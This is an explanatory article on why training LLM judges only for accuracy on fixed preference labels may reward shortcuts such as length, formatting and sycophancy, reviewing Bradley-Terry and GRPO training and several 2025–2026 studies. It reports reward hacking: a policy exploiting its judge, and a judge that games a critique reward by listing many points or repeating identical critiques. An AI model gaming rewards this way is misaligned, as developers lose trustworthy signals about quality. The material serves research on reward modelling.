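# Why training a judge for accuracy on fixed preference labels rewards shortcuts

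## How judges are trained on preference labels, and what a shortcut is

In the training of large language models, a judge is a model trained to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers need judges because many qualities they want in a response, such as a clear explanation or sensible advice, can't be checked against an answer key, and people cannot read the millions of responses that a training run produces. So developers collect a limited number of labeled comparisons, train a judge to reproduce the labels, and use it for later comparisons. They usually measure the judge by its accuracy, which is the share of comparisons on which its choice matches the label.

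A judge can reach high accuracy through sound assessment, which means checking the properties that make one response better than the other, such as whether the claims are true and whether the response answers the question. It can also reach high accuracy by relying on a shortcut, a cue that is easy to detect and predicts the training labels but is not what makes a response better. Length is the standard example. If annotators preferred the longer response in most of the training comparisons, a judge that only compares lengths will match most of their labels.

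It matters which of the two a judge has learned, because developers use judges at nearly every stage of building a language model. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) lists training and inference, where a judge supplies a reward or a check, and final evaluation, where it compares finished models. One common use is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the judge picks the one to keep. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the judge's verdicts become the reward and the model being trained, called the policy, shifts toward responses that score well. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) used the same judge for both.

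A fault in the judge then spreads to the policy. The AI company Reflection describes such a case in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Under the first version of its conversational training recipe, the policy's quality on a separate evaluation peaked early and then collapsed, because the policy had learned to exploit its judge. The final recipe lowers the reward for long answers to offset the judge's preference for them.

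### Preference pairs and who labels them

A judge is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks which response was preferred. Researchers write a pair as $(x, y^+, y^-)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the chosen response, and $y^-$ is the rejected one.

People label many of these pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset of such labels. The researchers took prompts from real conversations with chatbots and had two different models, from a pool of 17, respond to each. Three to five of the more than 6,400 annotators compared each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from one being much better to the other being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most, averaged and rounded them, and threw out pairs on which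 even those three were far apart. That left 40,476 pairs. Some of these were ties, which the researchers did not use for training judges.

The final label summarizes several annotators' opinions. Training a judge only on which response won leaves out their justifications. The label can also be wrong. Agreement among the annotators was high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect), but that figure excludes the outlying scores, and three people can agree on a response whose factual mistake none of them noticed.

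Other datasets use a language model as the annotator. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used datasets from 2023, so their quality depends on its judgement. GPT-4 matched the reference labels on 86.0% of RewardBench, a standard test set for judges. For the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with their order shuffled. It then averaged the scores and kept the 66,000 pairs in which the two responses' averages differed clearly.

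A third way is to build pairs whose winner is known in advance. Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 such pairs. For mathematics problems, the rejected response reached the wrong answer. For general requests, they had a model distort the original instruction and respond to the distorted version, so the rejected response did not properly answer the original.

### Scalar reward models and the Bradley-Terry loss

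One of the two main kinds of judge is the scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and a single response and returns a number. Developers typically build one from a language model by adding a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a score. To compare two responses, the reward model scores each separately and picks the one with the higher score.

The standard training method rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has some underlying score $r$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. In the notation of Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, lightly adapted:

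$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each response an even chance. Training adjusts the model so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the $N$ pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(m_i), \qquad m_i = r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)$$

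Here $m_i$ is the margin, the amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. If the margin on a pair is 2, the model gives the label a probability of 0.88, and the pair adds about 0.13 to the sum. The pair would add 0.69 at a margin of 0, and 2.13 at a margin of −2, where the model confidently favours the rejected response. A pair's influence on the model during training is proportional to $1 - \sigma(m_i)$, so pairs that the model gets badly wrong have the most influence, and those it already gets right by a wide margin have very little.

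Accuracy counts only how many margins are positive. The loss is a smooth substitute that training can reduce in small steps. Both depend only on the margin. If the preferred response gains two points because it is 300 words longer, the loss falls as much as if it had gained two points for being correct. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DynaCF* that this allows shortcuts, because superficial differences between the responses may correlate with the labels and the objective alone does not discount them.

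### Generative judges and the accuracy reward

A generative judge is a language model that reads two responses, writes a critique and then gives a verdict. Developers increasingly train such judges by reinforcement learning, using a method borrowed from training models on math problems. In the work on DeepSeek-R1, a rule checked only the model's final answer against the known solution, not the reasoning behind it. For a judge, the preference label takes the place of the known solution. The judge receives an accuracy reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, whatever the critique says. Whitehouse and colleagues use this as their main reward, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes supervision by preference labels alone as the typical practice.

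The usual method for turning rewards of 0 or 1 into changes to the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second model to predict the reward for a given question, then check whether the actual reward is higher or lower than predicted. GRPO instead compares the rewards of several answers to the same question.

It works like this. For one preference pair the judge writes a group of $G$ answers, each with its own critique and verdict. (The answers differ because language models sample their words at random.) Each answer $i$ gets its reward $R_i$, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

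$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The algorithm then raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in answers with a negative advantage. It also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

If six answers in a group of eight give the labelled verdict, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each of the six correct answers gets an advantage of about +0.58, and each of the two wrong ones gets about −1.73. If only one of the eight had been correct, it would have received about +2.65, because a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare in the group. If all eight verdicts agree, whether right or wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the judge learns from a pair only while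 its own verdicts on that pair still vary. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.

The whole answer gets a single advantage, which applies equally to every word of the critique and to the verdict. Two answers with the same verdict get the same advantage, even if one critique is careful and the other is nonsense.

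This kind of training raises accuracy a great deal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a judge with four billion parameters matched 60.0% of the labels before training and 83.2% after GRPO. Training the same judge to imitate a larger model's written reasoning raised its accuracy only to 64.7%. Generative judges can also beat scalar ones trained on the same data. In the HelpSteer3-Preference experiments, the best generative judge scored 84.2% on the RM-Bench benchmark, against 82.4% for the best scalar model. But generative judges use more than a hundred times as much computation per verdict, so scalar models remain in wide use.

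Developers sometimes add conditions to the reward. Whitehouse and colleagues found it useful to guard against position bias, a judge's tendency to change its verdict when the two responses swap places. They showed each pair in both orders and gave an extra reward only if both verdicts were correct. This check rules out position as a cue, but a judge that always picks the longer response still passes, because swapping the responses does not change their lengths.

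### What "fixed" means

The labels are fixed when no pair is added or relabelled in response to what the judge learns. Under GRPO the judge keeps writing new critiques, so the training text changes, but the pairs and their labels do not. If the longer response is the labelled winner in a pair, it is the winner every time that pair comes up. If the judge comes to rely on length, nobody adds pairs in which the longer response loses.

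Some developers keep updating their labels. Every two weeks, Reflection collected new human judgements of its newest checkpoints' responses to 200 to 300 prompts, and used them to recalibrate its judges. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls these labels the main defence against a policy that scores well with the judge without satisfying people. The labels also showed that annotators' preferences changed as the model improved. They gave most weight to coverage while the model was weak, and cared more about focus once it was stronger. *DeepSeekMath* tried a related scheme, repeatedly retraining the judge on new outputs of the policy mixed with 10% of older data. Both schemes can give the judge new evidence about its errors, which a fixed set of labels cannot do.

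### Shortcut learning before language-model judges

The problem is older than language models. In the early 1900s, a horse in Germany named Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission examined him in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the person asking the question, but only 2 of 35 when blinders hid the questioner. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had learned to watch for a slight release of tension in the questioner's face and posture when the taps reached the correct number. His owner did not know he was giving this signal.

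The ordinary performances could not have exposed this, because the questioner was always visible and nearly always knew the answer. The cue and the arithmetic therefore gave the same number, and Pfungst had to separate them.

The classic examples of shortcuts in machine learning come from image recognition. People tell solid objects apart by shape, but image classifiers trained on the large ImageNet collection rely mainly on texture, as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) recounts. This works on most photographs, but it could lead a classifier to mistake a hairless cat, with its wrinkled skin, for an elephant. Other classifiers rely on the background instead of the object. The paper distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the labels, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it.

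Models have also learned a shortcut in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that models answered yes whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. This rule works well on ordinary examples but fails on a pair such as "the dentist behind the pilot sneezed" and "the pilot sneezed", where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

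Ye and colleagues apply the idea to judges. They divide the features a judge can detect in a response into those that reflect the qualities people want and spurious ones that merely correlate with the labels in the training data. A judge that relies on the spurious features will do well on pairs from the same source as its training data and much worse on pairs where the correlation doesn't hold. In their example, most of the chosen responses in the training set agree with the user, so the judge learns to reward agreement and ranks the wrong response first when the better one disagrees.

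### The usual shortcuts in preference data

Length is the shortcut researchers have studied most. In one HelpSteer3-Preference experiment, a scalar reward model trained on the English part of the data preferred a concise good response to a concise bad one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the bad response was verbose. For a second model, trained on the multilingual part, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. DeepSeek evidently expected this problem, since it kept the chosen and rejected responses in its 66,000 pairs comparable in length overall.

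Formatting works in a similar way, because headings, bold type and bulleted lists are easy to detect and often accompany the preferred response. A confident tone works similarly and can raise a response's score even when the response is less correct. Going along with the user is another cue, so a response that accepts a mistaken premise or praises a weak idea may be preferred to one that objects. The literature usually calls this sycophancy.

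A particular model's style is harder to spot. If one model wrote most of the chosen responses and another wrote most of the rejected ones, a judge can match the labels by recognising which model wrote each response. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines pairs built this way. For pairs of Qwen models and pairs of Gemma models, the difference in length was already a trivial shortcut. For pairs of Olmo2 models, length was not, but stylistic habits such as bolding and hash marks could be enough for a simple statistical classifier to tell the two sources apart. Test sets can have the same flaw. In the mathematics portion of RewardBench, the chosen responses put the final answer in a typeset box, while the rejected responses put it after the heading "# Answer". When GPT-4 does the labelling, the labels can also reflect its known preference for its own responses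 and those of models trained to resemble it.

Each of these cues can be a sign of a better response. A longer response may cover more of the question, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Annotators also seldom mention these cues when they explain their choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the guidelines told annotators to attend to substance, and a language model that sorted their written justifications found stylistic factors in 5.9% of them and sycophantic ones in 1.4%. That is weak evidence that style had no influence, since people do not always know or report what swayed them. Even if style had no influence, length could still predict the labels, because careful responses tend to be longer. Whether length is a shortcut depends on how the judge uses it. Liu and colleagues point out in *DynaCF* that a long chosen response does no harm if the judge would still prefer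 it with the padding removed.

### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 preference pairs, and in 200 of them the annotators mistakenly preferred the worse response. A judge that correctly assesses every pair would match the label on the other 800. The rule "pick the longer response" also matches the label on 800.

Suppose also that the two are independent given the label. Once we know which response the annotators chose, knowing whether sound assessment picks it does not help us predict whether it is the longer one. Both then match the label on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs, and the other counts follow in the same way.

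| | Longer response matches the label | Longer response does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound assessment matches the label** | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| **Sound assessment does not match** | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Assessment and length favour the same response on 680 pairs (the 640 and the 40), so a judge's verdict on these pairs does not show which one produced it. The remaining 320 are conflict pairs, on which the two favour different responses. The label matches assessment on 160 of them and length on the other 160.

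A judge that always assesses and a judge that only compares lengths therefore both earn an average accuracy reward of 0.8. Real data will rarely be this balanced, but the tie is useful because if judges trained on such a set end up comparing lengths, the reason must be something other than a higher total score.

Researchers disagree about whether this training setup favours shortcuts, and why. Some blame the reward, which depends only on the judge's verdict and not on its critique. Others blame the data, in which length predicts the label too well, or the learning algorithm, which may learn an easy cue before a difficult one. A fourth view is that the worry is overstated and that accuracy rewards mostly favour sound assessment.

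## The case that rewarding only the verdict is the cause

In early 2026, two research groups at Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, argued that the accuracy reward itself is at fault. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, led by Zongqi Wang, measured how often judges reach the right verdict with a bad critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, led by Binghai Wang, compared judges trained with and without a reward for good reasons.

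### A verdict has only two possible values

Rewarding only the final answer works well for mathematics problems. The answer to a competition problem can be almost any number, so a mistake in the derivation nearly always leads to a wrong answer, and a right answer is good evidence of a right derivation. A judge, by contrast, chooses between two responses. If it guesses, its verdict will match the label half the time, and its critique will then earn the full reward even if it is worthless.

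Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's attempts contain flawed reasoning, that flawed reasoning still reaches the rewarded answer with probability $g$, and that sound reasoning reaches it with probability $h$. The share of rewarded attempts that contain flawed reasoning is then

$$\frac{p\,g}{p\,g + (1-p)\,h}$$

Suppose 40% of attempts use flawed reasoning and sound reasoning always succeeds. If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem 1% of the time, flawed attempts make up 0.7% of the rewarded ones. If a judge guesses between two responses whenever its critique is flawed, it is right half the time, and flawed attempts make up 25% of the rewarded ones.

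Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem in mathematics. Developers usually drop them from the training data or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Zongqi Wang and colleagues point out that developers of a judge can't do either, because the judge's task is to choose between two responses.

Guessing only adds noise, though. In the example, flawed critiques are 40% of those the judge writes but 25% of those rewarded, so training still favours the sound ones (a theorem about GRPO makes this precise). A shortcut is a bigger problem because it is right more often than a guess. In the earlier set of 1,000 pairs, sound assessment and the length rule each matched 80% of the labels. Setting $g$ and $h$ both to 0.8 leaves the flawed share of rewarded critiques at 40%, so the reward does not favour sound assessment over the shortcut.

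Because the accuracy reward ignores the critique, two judges can earn the same reward while giving very different reasons, as *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out. Critiques can therefore get worse without lowering the reward, but this gives no reason to expect that they will.

### How often a right verdict comes with a flawed critique

Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested the contrast with mathematics. They had models solve MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each solution with a reference solution, marking the reasoning and the final answer separately. For judging, they used the validation pairs of HelpSteer3, whose annotators had explained their choices in writing. They used a simple rule to check each verdict against the label, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score how closely the judge's critique resembled the annotators'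 explanations.

A right answer with invalid reasoning was extremely rare for every model on MATH-500 but common on HelpSteer3. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small judge trained with an accuracy reward, gave a flawed critique with 44.24% of its right verdicts. The rate was 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A good critique followed by a wrong verdict hardly ever occurred.

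In one of their examples, the question was about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picked the right response, but its stated reason was that both were factually correct and this one was better structured. The annotators had preferred it because the other response contained historical errors. A critique can also count as flawed if everything in it is true but it dwells on minor faults and misses the main one.

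The researchers tested the scoring method on 49 critiques that they had marked by hand. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each critique was correct, its answers matched their marking on 36. When they had it extract and compare the core points of the judge's critique and the annotators', its answers matched on 45. That is a decent result, but the sample is very small, and four errors in 49 is not negligible compared with a rate of 26%.

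A more serious problem is that the comparison judges derivations and critiques by different standards. A mathematical derivation passes if it is valid, but a critique passes only if it resembles what a few annotators wrote, so a valid point that none of them made can fail. This may explain some of the gap between MATH-500 and HelpSteer3. The figures also don't show what accuracy-only training does to a judge, since they describe finished models with very different histories. They do show that rewarding accuracy would often mean rewarding critiques that the annotators would not recognise as their own.

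### Adding a reward for the critique

If the verdict-only reward is the problem, rewarding the critique as well should help. Zongqi Wang and colleagues gave the judge nothing for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict, and a bonus $\lambda$ of up to 1 if the critique also resembled the annotators':

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } S \le 0.5 \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } S > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

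Here $S$ is an F1 score, which is high only if the judge makes most of the annotators' core points and most of its own core points match theirs. The judge lost a point for badly formatted output. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, the researchers trained a second model to predict the bonus, and kept updating that model as the judge's writing changed.

They then trained a seven-billion-parameter judge twice on the same data, once with the bonus and once without. The judge with the bonus did better on all seven test sets. Its reported average is 0.6481, against 0.6158 for the other judge, but its seven listed scores average 0.634. The gain is therefore about 1.9 percentage points, not the 3.2 implied by the reported averages.

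The difference was larger when they used each judge to train a policy. They compared the two policies on Arena-Hard v2, a set of hard prompts on which other language models choose the better response. Averaged over four such models, the policy trained with the bonus-trained judge won 52.33% of comparisons and lost 39.41%. Its responses were also shorter than the other policy's, so longer responses do not explain its wins.

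The critiques also changed. On the validation pairs, the judge trained with the bonus used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the accuracy-only judge. It used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more frequently, while the accuracy-only judge often used "comprehensive" and "clear".

The critique reward also had loopholes. An early version scored only how many of the annotators' points the judge recovered, and the judge learned to produce a very large number of points. With the F1 score and a longer run, it began repeating identical critiques, and its critique reward rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers had to tell the scoring model to check for repetition first.

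### How rationale consistency works

Binghai Wang and colleagues use a finer measure of whether a judge's reasons agree with people's. They call it rationale consistency, and it is the share of the annotators' specific reasons that the judge also gives.

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' written comments on a pair into separate, specific reasons. It drops vague remarks and merges duplicates. The researchers kept pairs with three to seven reasons, for a test set of 1,000 pairs with an average of 4.37 reasons each.
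2. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. In testing it may list only a fixed number, such as five.
3. Another language model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason that identifies the same fault with the same evidence scores 1, and a vague gesture at it scores 0.
4. Each of the judge's reasons may match at most one of the annotators'. This stops one broad complaint from counting several times. The procedure picks the set of matches with the highest total, $S_{\text{total}}$.
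5. It divides that total by the number of human reasons, $|H|$, and averages over all $N$ pairs:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_{\text{total}}^{(k)}}{|H^{(k)}|}$$

If the annotators gave four reasons and the judge matches one fully and another halfway, the pair scores 1.5/4, or 0.375. The strongest of 19 leading models scored only about 0.4.

The choice of model for the matching step makes little difference. Scores from a Qwen model and from DeepSeek-R1 agreed almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.983$). But both models used the same list of human reasons, so a fault in the list would affect them equally.

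### The same training with two different rewards

For the main experiment, Binghai Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on HelpSteer3 with GRPO, training each model twice and changing only the reward. One run used the accuracy reward alone. The other multiplied it by a score for the model's reasons, so a wrong verdict got no reward and a right verdict got more when the reasons were better.

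The score for the reasons was average precision, a measure from search-engine research that gives more credit for matches near the top of the list. At each of the judge's reasons that matches a human one, it takes the share of the judge's reasons so far that match. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If there are three human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56. If its third and fourth match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/4)/3, or 0.28. The judge therefore scores best by listing the reasons that mattered to people first.

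During training the two runs earned almost the same accuracy reward, but their reasons moved apart:

| | Before training | Accuracy reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3** | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| **Rationale consistency, creative writing** | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |
| **Reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other** | 17.76% | 61.97% | 0.05% |

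The creative-writing row comes from 207 pairs that a different group of annotators labelled. The accuracy-only judge also got worse on them. The combined reward's advantage over the untrained model shrank almost to zero (0.0141), so most of what the judge learned about giving human-like reasons did not carry over to a new kind of writing.

The last row comes from DeepSeek-R1, which sorted the reasons by type of flaw. Under the accuracy reward, the judge also wrote more reasons about format, length or tone alone, and more claims that nobody could check against the responses. The researchers suggest that it often picks a winner first and then praises it. In their view, careful checking takes a lot of effort and is only weakly related to the reward, so the judge drops it for simpler cues that bring as much reward. But the accuracy reward does not penalize effort, so something else must make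 the simpler cues easier to learn if their explanation is right, and the experiment does not identify it.

The judges' verdicts on other test sets are better evidence than their prose, because these scores do not depend on how a critique reads. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors without being swayed by style. JudgeBench consists of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

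| | RM-Bench, accuracy reward only | RM-Bench, combined reward | JudgeBench, accuracy reward only | JudgeBench, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B** | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

Judges with similar training rewards differed by six to nine points on JudgeBench. One would expect this gap if the accuracy-only judges relied more on cues that stop working outside the training data.

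Other explanations are possible. The combined reward gave the judge more information, since it drew on the annotators' written reasons as well as their choices. It could also rank answers by their reasons when every verdict in a GRPO group was right, whereas the accuracy reward would be the same for every answer and provide no training signal. The judge trained on the combined reward may have improved simply because it learned more from each pair, whether or not the judge trained only for accuracy had picked up a shortcut.

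The researchers also used the 30B judges to train a policy, and tested it on the two parts of Arena Hard v2. On creative writing, the policy scored 41.12% before this training, 62.00% after training with the accuracy-only judge, and 69.08% with the combined-reward judge. On hard prompts, the scores were 12.61%, 19.10% and 21.22%, and the confidence intervals of the last two overlap. The combined-reward judge's advantage is therefore clear on creative writing but may be noise on hard prompts. Even on creative writing, the accuracy-only judge produced about three quarters of the improvement that the combined-reward judge did.

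Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge learned to write reasons that matched the annotators' but then gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. Evidently, a judge can write reasons like the annotators' without basing its verdict on them.

Binghai Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that high accuracy can give a misleading impression of how a judge works. In AI safety the phrase normally refers to a model that has goals of its own and behaves well during training to hide them. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the judges have hidden goals, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that they do.

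### Do the written reasons show how the judge decided?

The step from bad critiques to shortcuts assumes that a judge's critique shows what its verdict rests on, and there is good evidence that it may not. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) gave judges two summaries of a document, one from a language model and one from an older system that extracts sentences from the original. The texts stayed the same while the labels varied. Some trials labelled the sources correctly, some swapped the labels, and some gave the summaries an impressive-looking badge that meant nothing. Misleading labels and empty badges substantially shifted both the judges' rankings and their explanations.

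Zongqi Wang and colleagues graded only the critique, which comes at the end of a longer chain of reasoning. The judge may have reached its verdict well before then. A judge trained only for accuracy could therefore assess the responses carefully and then sum up in stock phrases. A judge trained with the combined reward could also pick the longer response and then list the faults that annotators tend to mention.

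Even if a critique accurately records the judge's reasons, those reasons can differ from people's and still be valid. Sun and colleagues make this objection to both Alibaba papers, and they point out that a reason can resemble the reference but rest on a false claim. Annotators' short comments also leave things out.

The list of human reasons is also biased, because GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems and errors when building it. The list therefore consists almost entirely of faults, and a judge that explains its choice by describing what the winner got right will match few of the listed reasons. The fall in rationale consistency and the rise in one-sided praise are thus partly the same finding. The bias also helps explain why one-sided praise almost disappeared under the combined reward, which rewarded the judge for listing faults.

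In one published case that shows the effect, a user wanted a list of moves for a video-game character. The annotators found three faults in the losing response, including a missing section on the character's unique abilities. Before accuracy-only training, the judge named the missing section, and its remark counted as a match. After training, it made a similar observation, praising the winner for including all the required sections, but it did not name the missing one and scored 0 on the pair.

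The training prompt further complicates the case. Binghai Wang and colleagues told the judge to predict which response human experts would favour, using any criteria it liked. If experts tend to favour detailed responses, "Response B is more detailed" is a fair reason to predict that they would favour B, though it would be a poor reason to call B better.

A stronger test is to change the evidence and see whether the critique changes with it. Sun and colleagues edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to add or remove an important fault. A judge built on Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases when trained with their method, which rewards well-supported reasons, and in 64.5% without it. For a judge built on Qwen3-8B, the figures were 93.4% and 87.2%. These results indicate that the critiques depend on the content of the responses, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they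 do not establish how the model actually reaches its decision.

### What other groups found

The closest independent replication is *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly from the company StepFun and Tsinghua University. *R-Align* trained each of two Qwen3 models twice, once with an accuracy reward alone and once with a reward that required both the verdict and the reasons to be right. The training used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. The table gives the percentage of right verdicts whose reasons missed the point of a reference explanation, on HelpSteer3 and two other test sets.

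| | Before training | Accuracy reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3** | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
| **Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2** | 24.6 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| **Qwen3-8B, PPE-Preference** | 45.2 | 47.4 | 34.9 |
| **Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3** | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| **Qwen3-14B, RewardBench 2** | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| **Qwen3-14B, PPE-Preference** | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 |

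The larger model's reasons got clearly worse under the accuracy reward, as Binghai Wang and colleagues would predict, but the smaller model's reasons barely changed. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model's accuracy rose enough to raise the share of all pairs with both a right verdict and matching reasons from 62.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy-only training can evidently damage a judge's reasons, but it doesn't always. Rewarding the reasons improved them in every row.

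This measure again needs some caution, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. It wrote the explanations from the annotators' comments for HelpSteer3 and from the labels alone for the other two sets. Its own rate of mismatched reasons on HelpSteer3 was 5.6%, by far the lowest of any model in the comparison. Gemini 3 Pro is a strong model, but we would also expect a low rate from a model graded against its own explanations.

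Sun and colleagues saw no decline. They trained judges on pairs of critiques, one better and one worse, instead of using GRPO. When they left out the pairs in which both critiques reached the right verdict and only the quality of the reasons differed, agreement with human reasons still rose slightly, from 0.2059 to 0.2212. With those pairs included, it reached 0.2624. This is only a weak counterexample to the Alibaba result, because Sun and colleagues' judges first learned by imitating critiques that were selected partly for the quality of their reasons, including some written by GPT-4o.

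Their results also suggest that one-sided praise depends heavily on the critique's format. Their prompt asks for an observation about each response under every criterion. Using Binghai Wang and colleagues' definition of one-sided praise, they found rates of 3.6% without their method and 1.7% with it. Both are far below the 17.76% that the Alibaba group found even before training.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, had already seen an accuracy reward backfire in a related task. Their judge, built at Tencent, marks each sentence of an answer as correct or incorrect. They first trained it to imitate human annotators' reasoning, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only accurate marks, which made it worse at finding errors. Adding a reward for judging whether each sentence agreed with the supporting documents only partly helped. The judge beat its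 starting point on both main measures only after they also added extra reward for catching incorrect sentences. Because 86.86% of answers in their data were labelled correct, a judge rewarded only for its verdicts could do well by approving nearly everything.

Rewarding only a two-valued verdict can also teach a judge to check carefully. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that reads a step-by-step solution, marks each step as valid or not, and then decides whether the whole solution is right. Only the overall decision earns a reward, yet the judge learned to check individual steps without being told which were wrong. According to the paper, the reward selects for careful checking when the right verdict depends on whether the steps are valid. A two-valued verdict therefore produces a shortcut judge only if the labels also contain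 a cue that predicts the verdict about as well as checking does.

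## The case that the preference data are the cause

Another explanation is that the fault lies in the preference pairs, not in the reward or the learning algorithm. If length predicts the labels in those pairs, it is useful evidence, and any learner that is good at predicting labels will use it.

Ilyas and colleagues similarly argued in 2019 that image classifiers fail on slightly altered images because they rely on features that predict the labels but don't survive small changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the idea to judges. In one example, a reward model correctly ranked August 2, 1776 above July 4 as the date of the signing of the Declaration of Independence. It switched to the wrong date after the researchers added a warning to the right answer and a sentence calling the wrong one helpful and safe.

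### What length adds for a judge that can already assess

In the earlier set of 1,000 pairs, using both sound assessment and length makes a judge no more accurate than using only one of them. When the two conflict, the label matches each equally often, so the judge still gets 800 pairs right whichever it follows on those pairs.

But the judge can attach better probabilities to its choices, and the Bradley-Terry loss depends on those probabilities. A judge that uses only assessment does best by giving its favoured response a probability of 0.80 on every pair. Its average loss, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

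$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.500$$

A judge that also uses length can assign a probability of 0.94 when the two cues agree and 0.50 when they conflict. The 0.94 comes from the 680 pairs where the cues agree, because the label matches them on 640 of those pairs.

| | Pairs | Best probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment only** | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| **Both, where they agree** | 680 | 0.94 | 0.224 |
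| **Both, where they conflict** | 320 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| **Both, all pairs** | 1,000 | | 0.374 |

Using length as well as quality cuts the loss by a quarter, so training by likelihood pushes the judge to use length. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39 points. The judge with the lowest loss gives a response 1.39 points for being better and another 1.39 for being longer. A response that is both gets 2.77 points, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94. When the better response is the shorter one, the points cancel. This judge can identify the better response in every pair, but it still gives length as much weight as quality, so a policy trained against it would gain as much from a longer answer as from a better one.

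The accuracy reward creates no such pressure in this example, because it scores only verdicts. A second shortcut would change that. If formatting also matched 80% of the labels, independently of the other two, a judge that followed the majority of the three would match 89.6%.

### Annotators who favour the cue

The calculation assumes that when annotators mislabel a pair, they usually choose the longer response. They mislabelled 200 of the 1,000 pairs, and in 160 of those they chose the longer one.

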